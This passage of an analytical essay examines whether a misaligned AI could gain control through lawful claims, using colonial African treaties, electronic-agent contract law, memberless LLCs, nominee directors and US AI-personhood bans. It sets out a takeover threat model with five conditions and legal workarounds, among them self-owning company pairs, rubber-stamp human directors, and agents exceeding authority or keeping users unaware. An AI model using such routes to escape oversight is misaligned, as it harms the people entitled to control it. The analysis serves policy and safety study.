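# Could a misaligned AI gain power through legally valid claims?

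## What is the worry, and what does the colonial comparison add?

One way an artificial intelligence (AI) system might gain power that nobody meant it to have is through legally valid claims. It could buy property, sign contracts, set up companies and win lawsuits. Courts, land registries, banks and police would then recognize and enforce its claims as they do for any other owner or creditor, so the system would not have to break into these institutions. Most accounts of an AI takeover instead involve hacking, deception or weapons.

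The historical model for this idea is the treaties that European agents collected in Africa in the late nineteenth century. Local chiefs marked these papers with a cross, and companies and states then used them as grounds to claim whole territories.

### Claims and what stands behind them

Suppose Maria signs a contract to buy a flat from Paul. The contract is an agreement that a court will hold them to, so Paul must hand over the flat and Maria must pay for it. Once the sale is complete and the land registry has entered her name, Maria has title to the flat, meaning a legally recognised right to own it. She can have title even if Paul's cousin is still living there and refuses to go. In that case, she can take the contract and the register entry to court and ask for an order. If the cousin ignores the order, a bailiff will put him out, with police help if necessary. Without this last step,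 called enforcement, Maria's papers would be worth little.

The court checks whether Paul really signed and whether the flat was his to sell. It asks little about Maria, and in an ordinary case it does not ask why she wanted the flat or how many others she owns.

The buyer does not have to be a human being either. A company could have bought the flat, because a company is a legal person, which means the law allows it to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. LoPucki's law review article *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) counts corporations, partnerships, trusts and government agencies as legal persons, but not ships, animals or trees. Software is not a legal person either. It is property, like the flat, so it cannot own anything or make a binding contract. LoPucki worried that software might run a company, which can do both.

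A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It need not break any law to do so. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a thought experiment by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI all the world's laws and financial information and the goal of making as much profit as it legally could. Schneier guessed that the AI would find new ways around the purpose of the rules, including some so far beyond human understanding that nobody would notice them.

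How much power an AI could gain this way depends on legal formalism, which here means giving effect to a claim because it has the right legal form, without asking whether the bargain behind it was fair or what it will lead to. The clerk who enters Maria's name in the register is a formalist in this sense, with good reason, because selling a flat would be slow and expensive if every sale needed an inquiry into its fairness. In the philosophy of law, the term has an older meaning, the view that judges decide cases, or ought to, by deduction from rules. A judge could reject that view and still enforce a properly signed contract. Courts do sometimes consider more than a claim's legal form, and the AI's power would depend heavily on how often they did so for the claims it had gathered.

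### Who raised it

AI takeover was already a common theme in novels and films by 2018, when LoPucki remarked that neither science fiction nor academic writing had seriously tried to explain how AI would gain control. *Algorithmic Entities* offered part of an explanation. Drawing on work that the law professor Shawn Bayern had published from 2014 onwards, LoPucki argued that a company could act as an interface through which people would trade with the software as they would with any business, and that it would also shield the software from regulation. LoPucki mostly discusses criminal dangers, such as money laundering, terrorism and an online brokerage for assassins, and says less about an AI that patiently builds up lawful holdings.

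In *Human Indignity* (2018), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, described extreme wealth in the hands of "super-rich corporate AIs" as an additional existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Such companies would have free labour from machines, could undercut their rivals until they held monopolies, and could gain political influence through spending. They could also wait for their investments to grow. Yampolskiy calculated that $1 million invested for 150 years at the past century's rate of return would grow to $1.6 trillion.

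That figure is less alarming than it looks. It implies a return of about 10% a year before inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year over the same period, the final sum would buy roughly what $19 billion buys now, and several living people have more than that. So the warning depends on monopoly and politics, and the paper sketches what might happen there but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

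Yampolskiy also expected machines to find flaws in laws and contracts much as hackers find flaws in software, and to draft contracts with traps that people would struggle to detect. Contract law traditionally requires a "meeting of minds", a shared understanding of what the parties are agreeing to, and he doubted that a human and a superintelligence could reach one. He still concluded that successful legal attacks would probably do less harm than the direct threats from a malevolent superintelligence.

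By 2026, the use of law by AI had become a less unusual subject. Kolt describes AI agents, programs that pursue complex goals with little or no supervision, as "consumers of law" that will buy data under contract, negotiate licences and sue when the other side fails to deliver. Because these agents are not legal persons and cannot bring a case, Kolt suggests that they might enlist people to act for them, and points to websites that already offer people for hire to AI agents.

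### The colonial pattern

According to van der Linden's *The Acquisition of Africa (1870–1914)* (2017), European states and private parties between 1870 and 1914 relied mainly on treaties to acquire both sovereignty over African territory (the right to govern it) and property rights over its land.

The agents who collected these treaties often worked from printed forms. On the Royal Niger Company's form, which survives as *Sample of a Native Treaty*, the agent filled in the names of the chiefs, the extent of the territory and the price. The form already included the words "for ever" and a declaration for the interpreter to sign, affirming that the chiefs had understood. Hertslet's treaty collection lists 41 agreements that the British East Africa Company made on a single form between March 1888 and May 1890. The British government approved them on 30 June 1891. *The fraud that was the East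 Africa Protectorate*, in the Kenyan newspaper Nation, recounts that Frederick Lugard, who gathered treaties for the company himself, called its printed forms "an utter fraud" and wrote that no man who understood one would sign it.

A treaty from the Congo shows what such a paper could contain. The explorer Henry Morton Stanley made it with the chiefs of Ngombi and Mafela on 1 April 1884, acting for the Association Internationale Africaine, a body founded by King Leopold II of Belgium. Stanley printed the text in *The Congo* (1885). The chiefs gave up the sovereignty of all their territories for ever, along with the roads and waterways, the right to collect tolls, and all game, fishing, mining and forest rights. They also promised to help with the Association's works "by labour or otherwise". Each signatory was to get a present of cloth at the signing and one piece of cloth a month. The Association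 promised to protect the inhabitants and to take no occupied or cultivated land without agreement. Two senior chiefs, Tonki and Mampuya, made their marks.

It is hard to know what the chiefs of Ngombi thought they were selling. But eighteen days later, Stanley signed a supplementary treaty with the chiefs of Pallaballa to explain the phrase "cession of territory" in an agreement they had made fifteen months earlier. Under the new treaty, the phrase meant that the Association had bought suzerainty (overlordship), not the soil. The two sides probably wouldn't have needed this explanation if they had understood the phrase the same way from the start.

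Some African rulers were much better placed. Mwanga, the king of Buganda, had missionaries to advise him and bargained with Lugard over a detailed four-page treaty in December 1890, as Nation describes. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a member of the British Parliament asked in 1892 whether the king had been a free agent, and the minister replied that the reports showed Mwanga had signed voluntarily.

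Other powers then recognised the Association Internationale du Congo, which was by now the body seeking recognition and served Leopold's own interests in the region. *Britain and the Association Internationale du Congo, January 1884* (Swanepoel, 2025) describes this as a process of bargaining. The United States recognised the Association's flag on 22 April 1884 in return for a promise of free trade. France followed the next day, in return for first refusal if the Association ever had to sell its territories. Germany had also given recognition by November. Sir Thomas Lister of the British Foreign Office had written in July that the Association "cheats the natives out of their lands and sovereign rights", but Britain did not want to offend Germany and gave recognition in December. The Foreign Office used the treaties as its legal justification. Its under-secretary, Sir Julian Pauncefote, reasoned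 that they had created "Free States" by agreement with legitimate sovereigns, and that the Association merely governed these states.

Colonial claims held because Europeans backed them with force. Africa Is Country's *Who sold Nigeria to the British for £865k in 1899?* (2014) describes how the British exiled Jaja of Opobo, a ruler in the Niger Delta, for trying to export palm oil independently. At the time, Britain was enforcing private contracts that chiefs had signed in English.

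Lister's note suggests that the Foreign Office knew what was wrong with the treaties and used them anyway, because they gave a respectable form to a decision it had other reasons to take. Similarly, a government may honour an AI's claim despite a known defect if it gains by doing so. But even a formally sound claim may count for little once nobody powerful has an interest in honouring it.

### Five conditions

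An AI could gain control by this route only if five conditions all hold. If any one fails, the AI might still become rich or a serious nuisance, but it would not be in control. The conditions are linked, since money from early claims can pay for lawyers to defend later ones.

1. The AI can hold claims, or can control a person or company that holds them. Leopold's Association offers a faint parallel, as a private body of doubtful status until governments recognised its flag, but human beings ran it throughout.

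2. It can acquire many such claims. A single flat gives its owner power over a tenant at most. Printed forms made treaties cheap to collect, and software that drafts and negotiates could make contracts cheaper still, although the AI would also need money and people willing to deal with it.

3. The claims survive challenge. A former owner, a rival, a regulator or the AI's own developer might ask a court to set them aside. In the Congo the signatories had little chance of this: the chiefs of Nzungi agreed in March 1884 to refer all their disputes, including those with strangers, to the arbitration of the Association itself.

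4. Someone with force enforces the claims, and keeps doing so once it is plain where they lead. In Africa the Europeans who held the papers could call on European arms, whereas an AI would depend on the forces of the society it was displacing.

5. The claims add up to control. Here the comparison can mislead, because the chiefs of Ngombi signed away the power to make laws, and no ordinary purchase conveys that. The owner of ten thousand flats still pays tax on them, obeys the planning rules and can lose them to compulsory purchase. An AI would need to hold so much of what people cannot do without, such as land, electricity or credit, or to have so much influence over the people who make the laws, that a government could no longer afford to act against it.

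## Can an AI own property or make a binding contract today?

An AI cannot own property or be a party to a contract under any major legal system. It can still negotiate a contract that a court will enforce, because the contract binds the person or company that was using the software.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that lawmakers and judges had classed AI as an object, with no rights or duties of its own, wherever they had ruled on the matter. Kalantry (*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, 2025) knew of no court that had granted an AI personhood. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) still reported no AI system with legal personhood.

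In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia, and Tokyo gave online residency to a chatbot representing a seven-year-old boy. The law professor Simon Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, calls such gestures publicity stunts. Also in 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but no such status exists.

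### How software makes a contract for someone else

Lawyers deal with software through attribution, the rule that treats a program's actions as those of a human or company. When a station's ticket machine sells a ticket, the law treats the railway as the seller. Chesterman compares software to a pen, because a mistake binds the writer even if the pen slipped.

Online trade made some lawyers doubt whether this was enough. A contract is supposed to rest on an agreement between people, but an automated sale can take place without anyone on either side knowing about it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that nearly every US state has since adopted, removed much of the doubt.

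Suppose Maria tells an AI agent to buy a boiler for her flat for no more than $2,000. The agent finds a dealer whose software quotes prices and takes orders. The two programs settle on $1,800, and neither Maria nor anyone at the dealer reads the terms.

Under the Act, both programs are electronic agents, meaning roughly that someone uses them to start or answer a transaction without reviewing every step. Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the result. It also covers contracts between a human and a program, such as a purchase at an online checkout. Another section attributes each message to the person whose act it was, and under the official commentary, an electronic agent's acts count as those of the person using it. Ordinary contract law governs the rest, such as whether the dealer lied about the boiler. Maria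 has therefore bought a boiler from the dealer, and neither program is a party to the sale.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is narrower. Under the Act, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Other law determines when an action is attributable to a person.

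UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It is a template and has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Under the Model Law, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who an automated action is attributed to. If they have not, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

Under all these laws, a contract isn't invalid just because no human reviewed it. But the laws give the software no rights of its own, and the contract holds only if there is a person for the software's acts to bind.

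In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that passengers could claim the reduction after flying, which the airline's policy did not allow. As Blycha and colleagues recount, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this submission "remarkable" and rejected it.

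The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a misleading statement, not a contract that a chatbot had signed. But it is a direct ruling on whether software can be legally responsible for its own actions, and the outcome is what the electronic-agent statutes would suggest.

### When the agent does as its user asked

Maria's $1,800 boiler is the easy case. She authorised the purchase, so she owes the money and gets title to the boiler. If the dealer fails to deliver, she can sue. The AI has no claim to the boiler, even if it chose the model, negotiated a lower price and arranged the delivery.

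The treaty collectors in Africa were in a similar position. Stanley bargained at Ngombi, but the rights went to the Association that had sent him. An AI agent could likewise make thousands of enforceable contracts without owning anything itself.

It might still have a good deal of practical control. If Maria has let the agent run her bank account and her flat for years, she may no longer know what she owns. Chesterman notes that some scholars have compared AI to the slaves of ancient Rome, who were not legal persons but could trade with a fund called a *peculium*. The fund belonged to the master, who could take it back. Maria can likewise take back control by changing her passwords, and a court would support her if anyone objected. The AI's control lasts only as long as she leaves it in place, so a misaligned AI would have to keep her satisfied or keep her from noticing.

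### When the agent goes too far

Now suppose the agent finds a bulk discount and orders ten boilers for $15,000. Maria wanted only one, but the dealer wants payment for the whole order.

If Maria had sent a human buyer, a court would apply the law of agency, under which an agent's acts bind the principal if the agent had authority for them. Blycha and colleagues describe the usual forms of authority. Authority is express if Maria stated it, and implied if it follows from her conduct or the job she gave the buyer. It is apparent if Maria led the dealer to believe the buyer had it. An order for ten boilers would be outside any authority she had actually given.

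But software is not an agent in this sense, despite the name "electronic agent", because an agent must be a legal person, such as a human or a company. A court could apply the rules on authority by analogy, or it could treat the software as Maria's tool, like the pen. If the court treated it as a tool, she would probably owe the $15,000, because the order came from her program and the dealer could not see her instructions. That result is hard on Maria, but she was the one who chose the program.

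*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case about automated cryptocurrency trades, gives some support to the stricter approach. As Blycha and colleagues summarise it, the trades bound the company that had deployed the algorithm, whether or not any human had authorised or foreseen them. The statutes do not settle Maria's case. The E-SIGN Act requires attribution but does not define it, and under the Model Law she could argue that she was using the system to buy one boiler, not ten.

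In the document it filed in 2026 for its sale of shares to the public, Anthropic called it "unclear" whether and when an AI agent's actions could bind its user (quoted by Blycha and colleagues). Lawyers try to list every possible risk in such documents, so the passage does not show that courts disagree. Some banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that banks had no agreed standard for checking what a customer had authorised, or for deciding who is liable when an agent goes wrong.

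An AI agent that goes beyond what Maria authorized gains no property, however the court rules. If the order binds Maria, she gets ten boilers and a large bill, and she has a good reason to switch the agent off. If the order doesn't bind her, there is no sale.

It is more worrying if Maria likes the result, perhaps because the agent has resold nine of the boilers at a profit. She can then adopt the deal after the event, which lawyers call ratification, and nobody has much reason to complain. If an AI exceeded its instructions only when doing so was profitable, the one person entitled to object might rarely do so.

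### When nobody is behind the agent

Suppose instead that the program ordering the boilers runs on rented servers, pays its bills with cryptocurrency it has earned, and takes instructions from nobody. The dealer's software accepts the order without flagging anything unusual.

The agent may instead have a hidden user. The dealer then probably has a contract with that person, but finding them is difficult. Blycha and colleagues consider this a serious and growing problem. They argue that courts are much too slow to trace responsibility for agents that act at machine speed across many organisations, and they propose a public registry that would tie each agent to a legal person. They are developing the system they recommend, so they benefit if the problem looks large, but the banks' caution suggests that it is real.

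If the program has no user, there may be no contract, because a contract needs at least two parties and the dealer is the only one. Section 14 lets people make contracts through programs, but it does not turn a program into a person. Without a contract, the dealer need not deliver the boilers, and if it takes the program's money and sends nothing, the program cannot sue. If the dealer has already delivered on credit, nobody owes it the contract price, although on ordinary principles it still owns the boilers, since there was no buyer to receive title.

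A dealer who had lost money would look for someone to hold responsible, most obviously whoever runs the software. If that person was using it to trade, its actions are attributed to them, and they have a contract with the dealer. If they merely kept it running, the dealer might instead argue that they were careless to let it run unchecked, or that they had benefited at the dealer's expense. Neither claim would enforce the bargain itself, and either could fail.

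Courts and legislatures will often prefer to find a responsible person, because otherwise the victim bears the loss. California, according to Kalantry, already bars defendants sued over harm caused by AI from arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

The program's savings would be vulnerable as well. Alexander and colleagues describe an old procedure by which a court can take control of property without knowing whose it is. The case is against the property itself, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), and the ruling binds everyone with an interest in it. A case against an AI's savings would not make the AI a legal person, just as the wine case did not make the casks legal persons. A government that could gain access to the savings might therefore take them without first finding an owner.

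An AI that wanted courts to protect its holdings would therefore do better to have a person hold them on its behalf. Kolt suggests that AI agents might enlist people to act for them. However, that person would have legal title and could keep the property.

### Could the law make an AI a person?

A legislature could change this. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could grant AI legal personality, but that none has to and none should at present.

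Legal personality does not depend on being human or even alive. States have given it to companies, to temples in India and to a river in New Zealand. Chesterman sees little doubt that a state could also give it to AI systems, and expects that other states would probably recognise the new status. A grant by one country might therefore have effects well beyond its borders.

According to Chesterman, states have recognised legal persons either for convenience, as with companies, which let people pool money and give others somebody to sue, or for moral worth, as with human beings. Chesterman thinks neither reason yet justifies legal personality for AI. Trade does not require it, because the law already attributes contracts made through software to the people using it. And nobody has shown that today's systems have the moral standing that would make it wrong to refuse them personality.

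The main objection to making an AI a legal person is that people could use it to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its maker could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. To prevent this, some scholars would require the AI to carry insurance or hold assets. Kalantry doubts that developers would set aside enough, and points out that the companies behind an AI will almost always have more money than the AI.

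Some legal scholars dissent, and think it may soon be necessary to take legal action against the AI itself as well as the company that made it (Kaste, 2026, *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*). Alexander and colleagues agree that today's systems should remain legal objects, but argue that some future ones should become legal persons, because they expect the law to become less coherent if courts have to treat something very like a human being as property.

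Alexander and colleagues also distinguish between the legal personhood of companies and that of human beings. A company is a person because the law made it one, so a court can dissolve it or look behind it to the people involved. A human being has basic rights, such as due process, that a state may not take away. They favour the human kind of status for the most advanced and humanlike systems. If such a system proved misaligned, a government would find it much harder to undo that status than to dissolve a company.

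### The American bans

Some American states have tried to rule out AI personhood. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted twelve states in which legislators had introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI personhood or consciousness, or to make related rules. Four of those states had passed such bills: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026.

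Idaho's law is the oldest and one of the shortest. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) provides that "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The Utah Code (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, and its definition of personhood covers the rights of a company as well as an individual. Read literally, this would stop a Utah court from honouring a status that another country had given to an AI.

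The other two laws define "person." North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* excludes AI from the term in the state's statutes. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, points out that this governs how courts read the statutes and does not forbid anyone to grant personhood. Tennessee's law does the same and, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, also excludes algorithms, software, hardware and machines of any type.

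More states may follow. In September 2026, a Kentucky legislator announced a bill that would ensure AI isn't considered a person and prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026). But Oklahoma's bill passed the House and then died in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026).

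These laws mostly confirm existing law, since no court had treated an AI as a person. They do not stop people from using AI to trade, so Maria's agent could still buy her boiler in Boise. A later legislature can also repeal them.

These laws also leave companies' legal status intact. Idaho's law expressly preserves the status of companies and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022, and North Dakota's definition of a person includes organisations. Liebman records that the North Dakota bill would also have denied personhood to corporations before legislators amended it. The Tennessee law's sponsor told voters, in Elect Michele's *Machines are tools people are persons*, that it "does not change corporate law".

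*The Personhood Predicament*, by Forrest and Caravello, two lawyers at Paul, Weiss, describes a possible way around the bans. A company could have an AI model as its only asset and act only through that model, so the company would be a legal person even though the AI was not. A bill in Ohio, House Bill 469, would have made this harder by barring AI from owning or controlling property and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. None of the four laws in force contains such a rule. The bill had stalled in committee by June 2026, and in November Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported that the state was unlikely to pass any AI rules that year.

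## Can software control a company with no human in charge?

Software could probably control an American company with no human in charge, although no court appears to have ruled on whether the law allows it. Shawn Bayern, the law professor whose work LoPucki built on, argues that it does. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, known as members, write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement.

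*Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) starts from the fact that a program can hold and spend Bitcoin without a bank account in anybody's name. Bayern's example is software that manages a network of vending machines. The program could pay people to install and restock the machines, but it could not own them. Bayern proposed giving the program a company that could own them.

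### The company without members

Suppose Maria has written a program that runs vending machines. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps she could take:

1. She forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the program decides.
3. She transfers the program, and any equipment it needs, to the LLC.
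4. She withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The company still owns the machines, and it can rent a site or sue a supplier. It must also obey the law like any other company, and the state can dissolve it. But under its internal rules, nobody has the right to overrule the program.

On the second step, Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that an agreement can give legal effect to the state of an algorithm, much as a loan agreement can tie the interest rate to a published index. The program need not be intelligent, because a court only has to be able to check what its output was. It does need some way to respond to a lawsuit, because a defendant who fails to respond can lose by default. Maria could provide one by hiring a lawyer for the company before she left.

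### What happens when the last member leaves

The fourth step is the one critics attack, because LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has no members. More than twenty states have based their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, according to *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019). Under section 701(a)(3) of the model, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member.

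Bayern replies that the 90-day rule is only a default, so an operating agreement can override it. Section 105(c) lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the list includes some dissolution rules but not the 90-day rule. On this reading, Maria's operating agreement could let the company continue indefinitely without members.

States differ on whether an LLC can exist without members. Section 701(a)(4) of New York's LLC statute dissolves a company that has no members, with some exceptions. Virginia's statute allows an LLC to come into existence with no members, and sets no default deadline for finding a new member after the last one leaves. Bayern treats Virginia's statute as the clearest proof that legislators have accepted memberless companies.

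They accepted them for a modest purpose, though. The model act lets lawyers form "shelf" companies in advance and keep them until a client needs one. Bayern agrees that a shelf company is different from one that trades on its own.

Even if the 90-day rule did apply, Maria's company would continue to exist after dissolution while it collected what it was owed, paid its debts and disposed of its property. This process, called winding up, can take years, and Bayern suggests that the program could remain in control throughout. That would be of limited use to an AI seeking power, since a company that is winding up is supposed to be getting rid of its assets.

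### Scherer's objections

Bayern's main critic, Matthew Scherer, argued in a series of blog posts and then in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer 2018) that courts would not read the statutes this way. By Bayern's account, Scherer first argues that a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC, because New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". He also argues that the statutes assume throughout that members or managers are in charge, and that New York's refers to a manager as "him or her".

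Bayern answers each point. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute provides for companies without members. The model act defines a member-managed company as any company that is not manager-managed, so the term does not mean that a member must exist. Despite the wording "him or her", companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

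Bayern is persuasive on the definitions, but the definitions do not settle what the legislators wanted. A statute that gives a company 90 days to find a member seems to treat the lack of one as a temporary problem, which is very different from letting a company trade forever without members. LoPucki, who agreed with Bayern on much else, called the memberless reading "questionable" under both the New York statute and the uniform act.

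Scherer objects more broadly that the result would be absurd, and that courts avoid absurd readings of statutes. Bayern asks how the question would ever reach a judge. A robot's LLC might buy a house for $350,000, and the house might be worth $390,000 by the time the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC. If they sued, it is hard to say what wrong they would have suffered, or what a court should do with the house or the money the seller has already received. A company trading online might have completed millions of transactions by then.

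This is a good reason to leave past sales alone, but a court could do that and still order the company to wind up. Some statutes also specify who can ask for such an order. Under a Nevada provision (FindLaw's *Nevada Revised Statutes Title 7. Business Associations; Securities; Commodities § 86.495*), a company that is required to dissolve has 180 days to file the papers. After that, the Secretary of State or anyone harmed by the delay can ask a court to dissolve it. The neighbours might not qualify as harmed, but the Secretary of State would not need to show any harm. However, the provision only helps if the company was required to dissolve, and Bayern and Scherer disagree about that.

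Bayern takes consequences into account when he defends literal readings. He accepts that a software-run company might do harm, but thinks the law should respond to the harm rather than to the company's lack of members. His argument would therefore give little help to a company that had defrauded its customers, but much more to one that had quietly bought flats and paid its bills.

Bayern discussed a court challenge only as a hypothetical in 2019, and the question still seems open. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a law clinic that explored whether an AI could be the managing member of a Wyoming LLC, and presents Wyoming law as a way to test the hypothesis. One favourable state might be enough, because American courts generally apply the law of the state that registered a company to its internal governance.

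### Keeping members who cannot interfere

Bayern also describes arrangements that avoid the dispute over memberless companies. In one, Maria forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company still has a member, so the rule about companies without members does not apply. LoPucki thought this version would probably work in all or nearly all American jurisdictions.

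In another arrangement, human members remain but can do very little. Bayern imagines 1,000 strangers who each receive a small payment to join an LLC, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. If twenty promise to vote no, the other 980 are too few to approve one. More realistically, four enthusiasts could agree to leave the program alone unless all four wanted to intervene.

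Humans have less control over these companies, but they still have some. The four enthusiasts might all change their minds. A member can also ask a court to dissolve a deadlocked company, although courts rarely agree. If Maria stayed on as the sole member, she would normally have far more power, because she could rewrite the operating agreement and take the profits.

### Why software would want a company

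LoPucki calls a company or other legal entity an "algorithmic entity" if software controls it and no human does. The software must make the entity's decisions without human participation, and the software's author must no longer be able to modify it. A company whose owner leaves most of the work to an AI does not qualify.

To show what a company adds, LoPucki imagines a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom. Without a legal identity, it could collect the ransom in bitcoin but could not use the money to rent an office, open a bank account or go to court. It could pose as a human, but that would be fraud, and someone would eventually expect to meet the person. With a company, the program would not need to pretend, because people are used to dealing with a business through whichever employee is available. It could hire staff to see customers and lawyers to appear in court.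 It could also use its first company to form others.

The LLC also makes the software easier to sue, because a supplier then has a contract with the LLC and can, if necessary, have a court seize the LLC's property. An AI that relies on courts to protect its holdings therefore also risks losing them by court order.

Bayern sees little new danger in this, because software can already do as much with one willing person's help. LoPucki disagrees, arguing that a human partner might have scruples, can be sent to prison, and is much harder to copy than a program. The risk of a misaligned AI is a further reason to side with LoPucki, because a human partner may notice that the software is pursuing something nobody asked for, and can then stop it.

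Somebody still has to set up the first company and give up control of it. LoPucki suggests that people might do so to finance terrorism, to run a charity that could never depart from its founder's wishes, to escape liability, or out of curiosity. The Swiss legal scholar Daniel Häusermann was less worried. In a passage from his *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* that LoPucki quotes, he expected more demand for software-run companies with human purposes, such as profit or charity, than for companies that benefit no human at all. But a founder with a harmless purpose could still hand a company to a program that turned out to have a different purpose.

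### Corporations and foreign companies

Bayern thought software could not take over an ordinary corporation, because the law requires a human board of directors. LoPucki found that Delaware, the American state most successful at attracting company registrations, does not always require a board. Section 141(a) of its corporation law requires one "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the corporation's founding certificate.

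LoPucki tested this in 2016 by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate stated that it would have no board and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware issued the charter, later accepted an annual report that named no director, and still listed the corporation as in good standing in August 2017. The experiment shows that a registry will accept such filings, but a judge might take a different view, and LoPucki had put an LLC in charge, not a program.

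*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee, 2024) gives a more conventional account of the law, in which a corporation's managers must be human beings but a company can manage a partnership or an LLC. This is compatible with LoPucki's experiment, because BA 230 Corporation had no directors.

Rhee would use the same dividing line for AI. If the law made AI systems legal persons, Rhee would let them manage private, noncorporate firms but not serve as directors or officers of corporations, because corporations can do more damage to society. Rhee would also require federal registration, minimum capital and rules for removing an AI manager. These conditions might do more than the dividing line to restrain an AI that was accumulating property, since an LLC can buy as much land as a corporation.

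LoPucki examined the law of eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found it generally less permissive than US law. None of the eight allowed a company without members. All allowed one company to own another, but five required the owning company to appoint a human to act for it. The Cayman Islands were the most permissive, with an LLC that needed no human manager. Switzerland was the least permissive, requiring a human managing director who could not hand over responsibility for the company's overall management.

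In the United Kingdom, section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one human director. The Act also bars a company from being a member of its parent, which rules out Bayern's pair of companies that own each other. But LoPucki pointed out that one human director satisfies section 155, and corporate directors could outvote that person.

### The director who signs everything

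Section 155 does not require the human director to come up with any of the company's decisions. Suppose Paul accepts a fee to be the only director of a British company. A program chooses the company's investments and drafts its contracts, and Paul signs whatever the program sends him. The company still meets the requirement for a human director.

Paul may be breaking a different rule, that directors must act in what they believe to be the company's best interests, because he has not formed any belief about them. Shareholders would usually complain, but if the program also controls the company that owns the shares, there may be nobody to object until the business fails and its creditors go unpaid.

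Directors like Paul already exist. LoPucki describes an industry of nominee directors, who lend their names to companies and follow instructions. He cites Guardian reporting that two people had each held more than 4,000 directorships, which is too many for anyone to exercise real judgment over each company.

British law partly addresses this through the concept of a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. The definition is meant to cover the human behind a nominee. It does not cover a program, because software is not a person, although it might cover whoever was running the program.

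Paul has legal control, however little he uses it. He can refuse to sign or go to the police, and LoPucki accepts that a nominee might ignore the software's instructions or reveal what it is. The program has practical control only while Paul cooperates, much as Maria's agent controlled her bank account until she changed the passwords. A nominee is easier to arrange than Bayern's memberless company, but the memberless company matters because it would remove the program's dependence on a nominee's cooperation.

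An AI might not need a nominee either. The directors of an ordinary company could come to approve nearly everything their AI system proposed, because its proposals had been good and they were busy. This would break no rule about who may be a director. Ohio's stalled bill to bar AI from serving as a director or manager would not prevent it, because every director and manager would be human.

### Whether governments would notice

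LoPucki argued that governments could not control algorithmic entities because they often do not know who controls the companies they register. Delaware collected the names of the person who filed the papers and an agent who would receive legal documents, but neither had to know who was in charge. In a study that LoPucki cites, researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to firms in 181 countries that set up companies, and 22% of the firms approached required no identity documents.

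International standards ask governments to identify each company's beneficial owner, the human who actually owns or controls it. An algorithmic entity has no such person, so if it were required to name one, it would have to disclose that software controls it or lie.

LoPucki also doubted that governments would tighten the rules, because many of them compete to sell company registrations. In 2005 these sales brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. A state that asked searching questions could lose new registrations to one that did not, and existing companies could move theirs. Reyes (2021) reports in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several states had recently gone further and changed their laws to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code.

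LoPucki concluded that effective regulation would require governments to end this competition. That may be too pessimistic, because a government can control a company's property without controlling its registration. As LoPucki acknowledges, a state can seize what a foreign company owns within its borders and set conditions for doing business there. In practice, most governments have left the internal affairs of foreign companies to the place that registered them.

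## Would the AI company laws proposed in 2026 change this?

Two proposals from 2026 would allow a company to state openly that an AI manages it. Delaware's draft contains so many controls that an AI seeking power would do better with an ordinary LLC. Argentina's bill would change more, because it would allow a company with no shareholders. The company would still need people to sign on its behalf and to be liable for some of its debts.

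### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

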